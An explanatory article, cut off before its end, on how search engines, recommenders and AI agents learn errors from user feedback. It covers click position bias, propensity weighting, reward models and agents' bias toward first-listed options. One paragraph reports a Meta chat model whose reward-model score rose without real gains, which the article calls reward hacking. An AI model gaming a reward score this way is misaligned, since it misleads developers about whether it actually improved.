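# How self-improving systems learn errors from user feedback and ranked results, and the guard-rails against it

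## How a system learns from its users, and where errors enter

Many computer systems adjust themselves according to how people react to them. A search engine moves a result up the page after enough people click on it. Developers retrain a chatbot on the answers that earned a thumbs-up. An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks step by step using tools, keeps notes on its past work and consults them later. Feedback is useful because users know what they wanted, and they provide it for free. But users are sometimes wrong, and even when they are right, a system can draw the wrong conclusion from their feedback. A guard-rail is any measure that keeps such an error from becoming a lasting change, or that undoes the change afterwards.

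### One turn of the loop

Suppose a woman searches a recipe app for "lentil soup" and the app shows her ten recipes. She opens the third one, cooks it and gives it five stars. The app turns her reaction into a number, say one point for that recipe under that search. Overnight a program recalculates the order, and the recipe moves up to second place. The next evening somebody else runs the same search and reacts to the new order.

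This cycle, in which a system's output shapes the reactions it later learns from, is a feedback loop. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 180 papers, divides it into collecting data from users, learning from the data, and serving the results back to users, which closes the loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows the distinction between open and closed loops from dynamical systems theory. The loop would be open if the app's owners paid cooks to test every recipe, wherever it stood in the list, because new data would then arrive regardless of what the app had shown. It is closed once the app's own choices determine which recipes gather reactions. The paper's own examples are hiring software that learns only about the skills of the people it helped to hire,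 and a lending model that gets repayment data only from people who received a loan.

### What users give, and what it changes

The five stars are explicit feedback, a judgment the user gives on purpose. Opening the recipe, or going back to the list after four seconds, is implicit feedback, which the app treats as a judgment although she didn't mean it as one. Explicit feedback is clearer but scarce, and it comes from a skewed sample, since people mostly rate things they like or feel strongly about. Implicit feedback is nearly unlimited and takes almost no effort to collect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) described this trade-off for web search and warned that implicit feedback tends to be noisy and biased.

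In a chat, the user's next message often serves as a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and then has to write "I said YES or NO only." That message shows that the reply failed, even without an explicit rating. The lack of a reaction is much harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users copy a reply when they both like it and bother to act. Copying is therefore decent evidence of approval, but its absence proves very little, because many satisfied users have no reason to copy anything.

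User feedback carries information that models lack. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints from real chats and had models revise the faulty reply with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it, and a small model went from 26% to 53%. These figures are rough because an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these chats. A companion test gives firmer evidence, since the researchers planted the errors themselves and the judge agreed well with people. In that test, the large model rose from 86% to 96% and the small one from 43% to 78%.

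A reaction can change a ranking, as in the recipe app. It can also change a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine a neural network's output, or a memory, a store of notes that the model consults while its weights stay fixed. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that update their weights from agents that keep their weights fixed and rewrite the instructions and code around the model. Errors in a memory are easier to repair because an engineer can find and delete a bad note, whereas nobody can locate the effect of one misleading rating in a network's weights.

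### From a thumbs-up to a new version

A thumbs-up is not yet something a training algorithm can use. Developers first have to turn approval into a reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to raise. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. From these choices Meta trained a second model, a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. Training fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B comes out as

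σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The reward model can then grade replies that no annotator has seen. Meta also trained models to predict user actions, such as tapping a thumbs-up or writing again within ten minutes, but found this data noisy even after heavy filtering and gave it a supporting role.

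Preference tuning changes the chat model itself, making approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model that they can test, release or restore. To find out whether a new version is better in practice, they run an A/B test, which gives two versions to random groups of users and compares the results. Meta typically gave each version 10% of its traffic and compared them over a week.

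The twelfth version shows why the A/B test is worth running. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred this version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In the A/B test, the breadth of engagement barely moved (up 0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. The score had risen without a matching improvement in what it was meant to measure, which is the basic pattern of reward hacking. But Meta's A/B test could also mislead, because it measured how much people used the chat, and a reply can keep someone chatting without doing them any good.

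### Three ways in

Users may supply wrong information, through ignorance or malice. They may choose an item because it was listed first rather than because it was best. The system may also misinterpret a user's reaction.

A system can easily misread feedback even when the user is clear and correct. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort complaints from real chats, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and the rest as personal. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, it doesn't follow that pasta recipes in general should be vegan.

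A system can learn errors because it misreads its users or because the users themselves are misinformed. The two problems can look identical from the outside but need different fixes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on the day's attempts that a separate program had judged successful, based on the reactions of simulated users. In an online shop, some shoppers politely thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. An early version of the judging program mistook 15.8% of such give-ups and polite complaints for successes. A rebuilt version, which first checked whether the shopper had given any verdict on the result, reduced this to 1.0%. Kongsilp then moved the rebuilt version to a customer-service test, where the customers could not see the database the agent was supposed to change. It read their thanks correctly,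 but 80% of the conversations it approved had failed without the customers knowing. Catching these failures requires a check on the actual outcome, because reading the customers more accurately would not reveal them.

### Noise and bias

The damage from wrong reactions depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they err in the same direction. More data averages out random errors (noise) but not errors in one direction (bias).

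Suppose 101 people independently judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. On average, about 30 of them are wrong, but the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are, so it is right more than 99.99% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
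|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

Training a model on user feedback often works like a majority vote, so the result depends on whether the individual rater is right more than half the time. Radlinski and Joachims simulated thousands of people searching and clicking, and had a search engine infer from the clicks which of two documents was better. In their noisiest setting, 48% of these inferences were wrong. The ranking still improved over successive rounds, although the researchers suspected that their set-up had helped.

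A small bias is most dangerous in data that is also noisy, and data from users usually is. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an image classifier to say whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad. In one run they assigned the labels at random, except that 53% of them said "sad". The classifier went on to label every group sad, because always giving the more common label was the best available guess. When they put the same bias into otherwise accurate labels, the classifier's bias stayed at 3%. Collecting more biased data does not help because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model fitted to it settles on the wrong answer however large the sample.

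### Why a loop is worse than a single mistake

All of this could happen in a single round of training, but the mistake would not grow. In a loop, the mistake can grow because it alters the data for the next round.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example that can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers. A training set has 300 photos of women in hospital clothes, 200 of them labelled "nurse", and nothing in the photos shows whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photo "nurse". If it labels the next 300 photos and they join the training data, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, and to 89% after another round. This increase comes from the model's own labels, without any user lying or any new bias from outside. If people label half of the new photos in each round, the share is 75%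 after one round and never exceeds 83%.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a general version of this. If each round of training adds at most δ of bias beyond what its data contained, and each round brings *m* new examples from people and *k* from the model, the total drift never exceeds δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. This limit depends on the share of new examples that come from people. It is 2δ if half of them do and 10δ if a tenth do. Bias therefore need not grow without limit, and Pagan and colleagues note that some loops even reduce it.

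A biased system can also change its users' judgments. In the main experiment by Glickman and Sharot, volunteers called 53% of the groups of faces sad when the true figure was 50%. A classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% sad. New volunteers, who started with almost no bias, then worked alongside this classifier, and by the last block of trials they called 61% of the groups sad in their own initial answers. Volunteers who worked with other people instead showed no such drift. If the classifier were then trained on answers from the volunteers who had worked with it, it would be learning partly from its own output, and this would be hard to detect because the volunteers answered in good faith.

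Timing also matters, because an early error can affect every later round. Kongsilp ran 20 copies of the shopping model with judging programs that relied on the shoppers' reactions. Seven copies trained on at least one failed attempt on the first night, and six of them ended their two weeks with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it never received a lesson. Each copy received at most six lessons on the first night, so a single bad one had a large effect. The collapsed models mostly stopped buying anything, so they had little except failures to learn from the next day. These were very small models with simulated shoppers, and one bad example might well have little effect on a larger model with more lessons per night. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that errors also accumulate without retraining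 when an agent keeps rewriting its memory, whereas in a fixed store each error affects only the lookup that retrieves it.

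## Clicks on search results

A page's clicks depend partly on its place in the list of search results, but early attempts to train search engines on clicks often treated each click as a vote for the page. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied how much position matters by recording people's eye movements during Google searches.

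### Looking and clicking

In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates typed their own queries to answer ten questions, such as when New York held its Democratic primaries or where to find the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 students. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked less at lower results, with a marked drop around the sixth or seventh, where most people had to scroll.

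Google's first result is usually better than its second, so this doesn't yet prove a bias. In the second phase, the researchers put a server between Google and 22 new students to change the order of the results, and no one noticed. One group got Google's normal ranking, another got the top two results swapped, and a third got the whole page reversed. The groups were small, with usable eye-tracking data from six, five and five students.

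Separate judges compared the summaries of the results, so the researchers knew which of the top two was better. The table counts the results pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two.

| Ranking shown | Clicks when judges preferred rank 1 | Clicks when judges preferred rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 on rank 1, 1 on rank 2 | 5 on rank 1, 2 on rank 2 |
| Swapped | 15 on rank 1, 1 on rank 2 | 10 on rank 1, 7 on rank 2 |

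The better result won 34 times out of 36 when it was in first place, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was in second. If the order made no difference, it would have won equally often from both places. The researchers called this trust bias, meaning that people rely on the search engine to have put the best result first. Across all 85 results pages in the normal group, students clicked rank 1 on 36 pages and rank 2 on 7. These counts are low, and many come from the same few students, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

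Relevance still affected which results the students clicked. The mean rank of the clicked results was 2.66 in the normal group and 4.03 in the reversed group. The mean would have stayed at 2.66 if the students had gone by position alone, and would have risen to about 8.3 on a page of ten results if they had clicked the same pages regardless of position. They evidently did some of both, but position had more influence. The reversed group also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

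Clicks also depend on the quality of the other results. For clicks in the top five places, the researchers checked how the judges had ranked the clicked result, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 2.67 in the normal and swapped groups and 3.27 in the reversed group, so students who saw worse results clicked on worse ones. Because of this quality bias, a click shows at most that a result looked better than its neighbours.

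Two later experiments also reversed the list, but they differed in how strongly position affected clicks. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, had 30 science students in Dublin answer computing questions on an imitation of Google. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks when it was listed first and 10% when it was listed last. The tenth result went from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, tested 25 students in Germany in 2016. They were repeating a 2007 study by much the same team as the 2005 one, with the same three conditions. Google's best result drew about 80% of first clicks when it was listed first, 55% when second and about 50% when last. Position had more influence than relevance on where these students looked, but much less on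 what they clicked.

Most of the German students were studying library and information science or a related field, so they may have been unusually careful searchers. They also rated the results themselves right after using them, and a person who has just clicked a page may well rate it higher for that reason. Even so, the gap between 10% and 50% is large enough that search engine operators can't safely rely on a figure for position bias measured on someone else's users.

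Keane and colleagues also doubted that trust was the cause. They thought it more likely that people stop at the first result that looks good enough. The cause affects which correction is needed. Correcting for unseen results can help if people stop before they see the lower ones. But if people see the lower results and still defer to the engine's order, the click itself is misleading.

### Learning from skipped results

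Joachims and colleagues proposed reading clicks as comparisons. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they have probably seen the second and passed over it, so the engine can infer that the third is better. The eye-tracking data supported this, since students had looked at the second result 83% of the time before clicking the third. Someone who clicks results 1, 3 and 5 thus provides preferences for 3 over 2, 5 over 2 and 5 over 4.

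In the first phase, these preferences agreed with the human judges 80.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, agreement stayed between about 80% and 88% whichever ranking the students saw, although the margins of error reached nearly ten points because there were so few students. Agreement was slightly lower, at 78.2%, when judges assessed the full pages instead of the summaries.

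One of the other rules the researchers tested assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it. It matched the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase, but such a test can easily overstate how well a method works. The preferences this rule produces mostly repeat Google's own order, which is usually right, so it would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the first link every time. When the list was reversed, the rule's accuracy was 70%.

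The rule about skipped results has the opposite weakness. It can only produce preferences that contradict the current order, because a user can't skip a result to reach one above it. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) pointed out that a ranker trained on such preferences tends to reverse the list. They proposed counting clicks again, but giving more weight to clicks on results that few people see.

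### Dividing by the chance of a look

The method starts from the examination model, in which a user clicks a result only after looking at it and judging it relevant. If looking depends only on the rank *k*, the probability of a click is

P(click) = *p*<sub>k</sub> × *r*,

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the propensity of that rank, the probability that a user looks there, and *r* is the probability that the page is relevant to the user. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by *p*<sub>k</sub>. If half of all users look at a rank, each click there counts double, standing in for one from a user who would have clicked but never looked.

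Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Page A is relevant to 50% of them and ranks first, where everyone sees it. Page B is relevant to 70% of them but ranks second, where half of them see it.

| | Page A, rank 1 | Page B, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would find it relevant | 500 | 700 |
| Chance that a user looks | 100% | 50% |
| Clicks | 500 | 350 |
| Weighted clicks | 500 | 700 |
| Weighted clicks if the engine assumes 80% for rank 2 | 500 | 437.5 |

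Raw clicks put A ahead, although B is the better page. If B had started on top, it would have received 700 clicks and A only 250. An engine that ranks by raw clicks therefore keeps whichever page started on top. The weighted count puts B ahead in either case.

The weighted clicks are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the number of users who would find the page relevant. A user to whom the page is relevant looks and clicks with probability *p*, and the click counts 1/*p*. With probability 1 − *p* the user doesn't look and adds nothing, so the user's average contribution is *p* × 1/*p* = 1. A user to whom the page is irrelevant never clicks and contributes 0. Adding these averages over all users gives the number who would find the page relevant, although the total from a single batch of 1,000 searches can still be too high or too low.

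Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel train a ranker to order pages for many different searches. For each click, they take the rank that a candidate ranker would give the clicked page and divide it by the propensity of the position where the click happened. They then add up the results and choose the candidate with the lowest total. In the example, keeping A first gives a total of 500 × 1 + 700 × 2 = 1,900, and putting B first gives 500 × 2 + 700 × 1 = 1,700. With unweighted clicks the totals would be 1,200 and 1,350, and A would stay first. Unclicked results add nothing to the total, which helps because nobody can tell whether the user rejected them or missed them.

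The proof needs several things to be true:

- Every relevant page must have some chance of a look. If nobody ever looks at rank 50, no weight can recover the missing clicks.
- The propensities must be right, at least relative to each other. Doubling all of them changes no ranking.
- Looking must depend on things the engine can record, such as rank, and not on how relevant the page is to the user. This fails if people stop scrolling once they find a good result, because the chance of a look then also depends on the results above.
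- Stray clicks must be equally common at every rank. Suppose users who look at a page click it 90% of the time if it is relevant and 10% of the time if it isn't. The weighted scores become 500 for A and 660 for B, which are no longer exact but are still in the right order.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a wrong propensity. If the engine uses an estimate that 80% of users look at rank 2, B scores 437.5 and A stays first. Any estimate below 70% would have put B first. An estimate that is too high weakens the correction, and at worst the engine ranks results by raw clicks again.

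Underestimating the chance that users look at a result can introduce a new error. If B were relevant to only 40% of users, it would get 200 clicks and should score 400, below A. An engine that put the chance of a look at 30% would score B at 667 and rank it above A, the better page. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel found the same asymmetry in simulations, where their ranker tolerated propensity estimates that were too high for the lower ranks but could perform worse when they were too low.

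### Measuring who looks where

Most search engines can't track their users' eyes, so they have to estimate the propensities another way, most directly by swapping results at random. If page A gets clicks from 50% of users at rank 1 and from 25% when a random swap puts it at rank 2, then users look at rank 2 half as often as rank 1. The page's relevance cancels out because it is the same page in both places. In a live search engine for scientific articles, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen rank between 1 and 21 for seven days. They estimated that users were about 12% as likely to look at the least-viewed rank as at the first.

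Randomly swapping results is itself a guard-rail. A page that always stays at rank 2 can get only the clicks that rank 2 allows, and swaps occasionally move it to rank 1. The engine needs to swap results in only a small share of searches, because it can apply the propensities it measures there to all its other clicks.

Users who get the swapped lists see worse results. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, measured how much worse in two Google services that search people's own emails and stored files. They used the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the clicked result, which is 1 if everyone clicks the first result and 0.5 if everyone clicks the second.

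| Intervention | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top results (three for email, five for files) | −13.9% | −31.0% |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Swap neighbouring results further down | no significant change | no significant change |

Swapping neighbouring results gave nearly the same propensities as shuffling the whole list, with much less harm. Multiplying the ratio of propensities between ranks 1 and 2 by the ratio between ranks 2 and 3 gives the ratio between ranks 1 and 3, and so on down the list. Only the swap that moved the top result did measurable harm, but at least one such swap is necessary to compare the other ranks with the first.

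Wang and colleagues therefore tried to infer the propensities from ordinary logs. Their method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess for each rank's propensity and each result's relevance, and uses these guesses to estimate whether the user looked at each unclicked result. If page B's rank has a propensity of 50% and page B has a relevance of 70%, there is a 77% chance that a user who didn't click it never looked at it, and a 23% chance that the user looked and rejected it. The program then re-estimates the propensities and relevances from these probabilities and the recorded clicks, and repeats the process. In this case the estimates settled after about ten rounds.

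This normally requires the same document to appear at several ranks, which rarely happens with private emails. The researchers instead predicted relevance from the features the service already used for ranking, so that similar emails at different ranks could substitute for the same email. The resulting propensities were close to those from the random swaps.

### What can still go wrong

Weighting removes bias but adds noise. Suppose a page is relevant to 70% of users but ranks so low that only 1% look at it. In 1,000 searches it gets about seven clicks, each counting 100. The true score is 700, but chance routinely moves the estimate anywhere between about 440 and 960. For page B at rank 2, the corresponding range is only about 670 to 730. A common remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 10%, the seven clicks count 10 each and the score is 70, which is much steadier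 but far too low.

Whether this trade is worth making depends on the amount of data. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, a ranker trained on raw clicks beat the weighted one when clicks were few, though clipping narrowed the gap. With more clicks, the weighted ranker kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on complete human judgments. The ranker trained on raw clicks barely improved, because more data doesn't remove its bias.

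Trust bias causes a different kind of error, since it affects people who have seen the result. Suppose some of the 500 users to whom page A is irrelevant click it anyway because it comes first. A's propensity is 100%, so each of those clicks counts in full. If more than 40% of these users click, A scores above 700 and overtakes B again, even though the engine has the propensities exactly right. Dividing by propensity can't fix this, so the engine would also need to estimate how many clicks at each rank come from trust alone and subtract them.

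Estimates from ordinary logs can also be biased because the old ranker chose the positions. If it had correctly put B first and A second, their click rates would be 70% and 25%. Comparing only these rates would suggest that users look at rank 2 about 36% as often as rank 1, when the true figure is 50%, because part of the difference comes from B being the better page. Correcting with the 36% figure would count A's 250 clicks as about 700, the same as B's. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, argue that this confounding also affects methods that learn propensity and relevance together, and that it gets worse as the old ranker gets better. If so, the correction would work best in academic simulations, which often start from a poor ranker, and worst in mature search engines.

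In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) dispute part of this. They studied two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One neural network estimates relevance from a page's features, another estimates the effect of its position, and the model adds the two estimates to predict clicks. Only the relevance network then ranks results for users. Because the model accounts for both relevance and position, a good earlier ranker shouldn't by itself distort its estimates. The paper attributes the problem to two other causes.

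One problem is a lack of variety in the logs. If B only ever appears at rank 2 and 35% of users click on it, its record fits a propensity of 50% and a relevance of 70% just as well as a propensity of 100% and a relevance of 35%. More logs of the same kind can't settle which is right, but swapping pages between ranks can. The swaps needn't cover every pair of ranks, as long as they link all the ranks together, for example with one page appearing at ranks 1 and 2, another at ranks 2 and 3, and so on. Pages with similar features at different ranks can also work if the model gives similar pages similar scores.

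The other cause is a model that can't fully capture how users behave. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that if the model can represent users' behaviour exactly and the logs are varied enough, the old ranker's choices add no bias. If the model is imperfect, its errors may correlate with the old ranker's placements, which increases the bias. In one of their simulations, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model was given only 100. The new model then attributed some of the effect of the missing features to position. This could easily happen in a company where nobody wrote down the business rules behind earlier rankings. The researchers reduced the effect by giving more weight to examples where the old ranker had rarely shown that page at that rank. This helped only if the old ranker had varied the order of its results.

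Propensities are also averages over different people. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that existing corrections implicitly treat all clicks as coming from one "average" user. Suppose half the users always look at rank 2 and half never do, and B is relevant to 90% of the first half and 50% of the second. The average propensity is 50% and the average relevance is 70%, as before. But B gets 450 clicks and scores 900 instead of 700, because the users who look at rank 2 are also more likely to find B relevant.

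### Results from real search logs

Much of the evidence for the correction comes from simulated clicks, which usually follow the same examination model that the correction assumes. Tests with real users are fewer, and their results are mixed.

The most favourable result comes from the live test in the search engine for scientific articles. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel trained one ranker on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks from the same 21 days. They merged the two rankers' results into a single list for each user and counted which ranker's results drew more clicks. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker, the weighted ranker won on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, but the service was small and the rankers had about 7,000 clicks to learn from.

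Wang and colleagues had far more data, about four million queries a week from each of the two Google services. With propensities from random swaps, the correction improved the ranking by 2.14% for emails and 0.15% for files. With propensities inferred from ordinary logs, it improved the email ranking by 1.95% and barely changed the file ranking (−0.07%). However, the researchers computed these scores from past clicks weighted with the propensities from the swaps, and so assumed that the examination model was correct.

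The largest public test uses 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and about 7,000 queries with expert-graded results. The researchers who published the data tried four corrections and found no clear advantage over a model trained on raw clicks. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected flaws in that comparison, partly because a random ordering of the results scored higher than every model in it. They cleaned the data, re-estimated the propensities and tuned each method separately.

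Position bias was clearly present. Four ways of estimating it gave similar answers, including three that compared clicks on the same page at different ranks. The corrected models predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, but they didn't reliably produce better rankings. The table gives their scores on a measure that adds up the experts' grades, with more weight on results near the top. A random order scores 6.69.

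| Model | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small ranker, trained on each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small ranker, trained on whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, trained on each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, trained on whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Training on whole lists made more difference than the correction did, and inverse propensity weighting made the language models considerably worse. Other corrections did somewhat better. For instance, a two-tower model raised the language model in the third row from 7.25 to 7.46, still well below what training on whole lists achieved with raw clicks.

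It is hard to blame the correction alone, because BM25 beat every model trained on clicks, corrected or not. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, reached 9.54. Models that were trained on clicks with the BM25 score as an added input ranked pages worse than BM25 by itself. Evidently the clicks and the experts' grades measured different things. Hager and colleagues suggest that the experts may not value the same pages as people in the middle of a search. They also note that the training data covered only the top ten results, while the experts graded pages drawn from the top thousand. The Baidu study is therefore good evidence that removing position bias doesn't guarantee a ranking that experts prefer, but weaker evidence about whether it helps users.

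In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024) corrected for position bias in the ranker behind the search and browsing pages of Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and measured the effect on users directly in an A/B test. They trained the ranker on 250 million sessions and gave it each item's position during training, so that it could learn the effect of position separately. When ranking for customers, they set the position to the same default value for every item. They chose this method over inverse propensity weighting, which is noisy and requires propensities that are hard to estimate accurately.

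Over several weeks, the correction spread attention over more items without significantly changing customer engagement or the financial measures. The average popularity of the top six items fell by 5.7%, and the share of the catalogue that accounted for the most popular tenth of all interactions grew by 3.1%. This gain is modest, but it weakens the feedback loop, because the next version of the ranker learns from data in which fewer items got their clicks because they had earlier been ranked at the top.

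## AI agents that choose from ranked lists

An AI agent can read a whole page of results at once, so it doesn't need to stop at the first one that looks good enough. If agents judged every option on its merits, a system could learn more from their choices than from human clicks. Recent experiments suggest that some models come close to judging options this way, but only when they see all the options together and can't see what others chose.

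### The first result and the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market for Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, and paid for one of their offers. To test for position bias, the researchers gave the customer's agent three identical businesses and varied only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

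The order in which offers arrived mattered far more than a business's place in the list. Agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose between contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to a business's place in the list.

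Accepting the first offer harms the customer only if another offer is better. The evidence that it does harm is indirect. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of getting what they wanted, minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers sometimes arrived first. The longer lists may also have confused the agents. When agents accept the first offer, a business has more reason to reply quickly than to improve its offer.

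### Choosing a hotel

Two studies from 2026 gave models all the options at once. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models choose among five invented hotels, randomising each hotel's price, rating, other details and place in the list. They collected 3,024 choices per model. On average, the models were 2.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the hotel listed first than the one listed second, and 3.7 points more likely to recommend it than the one listed fifth.

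Raising the price from $129 to $249 a night lowered a hotel's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points, or a quarter of a point per dollar. Being listed first rather than in one of the other four places raised a hotel's chance by 2.9 points on average, about the same effect as cutting its price by $12 a night.

Most of that 2.9-point average probably comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points, while most of the other models were nearly neutral. If all twelve models count equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributes about 2.2 of the 2.9 points. At most 0.7% of the models' stated reasons mentioned position, so their explanations gave almost no hint of the effect. Two of the three authors work for a travel company, which also paid for the computing, although it has no obvious interest in this result.

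*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, giving each choice in both orders. A model that ignores position would pick the hotel listed earlier 50% of the time. Five small models picked it 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality: Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B did weigh the hotels' features despite being smaller than three of those five, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of the other 23 models favored one position less strongly. Mistral-Nemo 12B picked the earlier hotel 81% of the time and the larger Gemma 3 models 56% to 66%, while the other Qwen3 models preferred the later hotel and picked the earlier one only about 20% of the time.

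Asking in both orders lets Kireyev separate a model's taste from its position bias. For two hotels, his formula is

P(choose the first) = σ(*c* + *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>),

where σ is the same function as in a reward model, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the attractiveness of the two hotels, and *c* is the pull of first place. Suppose a model picks hotel A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. Swapping the hotels reverses *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub> but leaves *c* alone, and the two percentages fit only if A's extra attractiveness and the pull of first place are both about 1.1. Between two equally good hotels, this model would pick the first 75% of the time.

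An option's position in a list influences an agent's choice more when the options are hard to tell apart. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where the other signals were weak. When the models worked from images, position determined nearly every choice.

The newest and largest models in these tests show little bias towards the top of a written list when the items clearly differ. The hotel test included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the top position a very large advantage. Because that test showed all the hotels together, it couldn't measure whether a model would wait for a second offer. In the marketplace experiment, the most recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, took the first offer every time in some cases.

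Models that answer questions from retrieved documents face the same problem. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the position of the relevant document affected performance less in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, than in other models. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much each document contributed to a model's answer. The first documents contributed most when the list was in ranked order, but documents in all positions contributed about equally when the list was shuffled. This suggests that the models had relied on the first documents because of their content rather than their position.

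### Music Lab with AI agents

Small biases can grow if later agents see what earlier ones chose. The best-known experiment on this is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They divided people among separate copies of a website, where people could browse 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. In one copy nobody saw what others had downloaded, and in eight others each song carried its download count from that copy. The counts made the hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which sorted the songs by downloads. Even so, the most appealing songs tended to recover from a bad start.

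*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. It used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could know them from its training data, and gave each agent a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised that song's count before the next agent's turn.

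Each model populated 17 worlds of three kinds:

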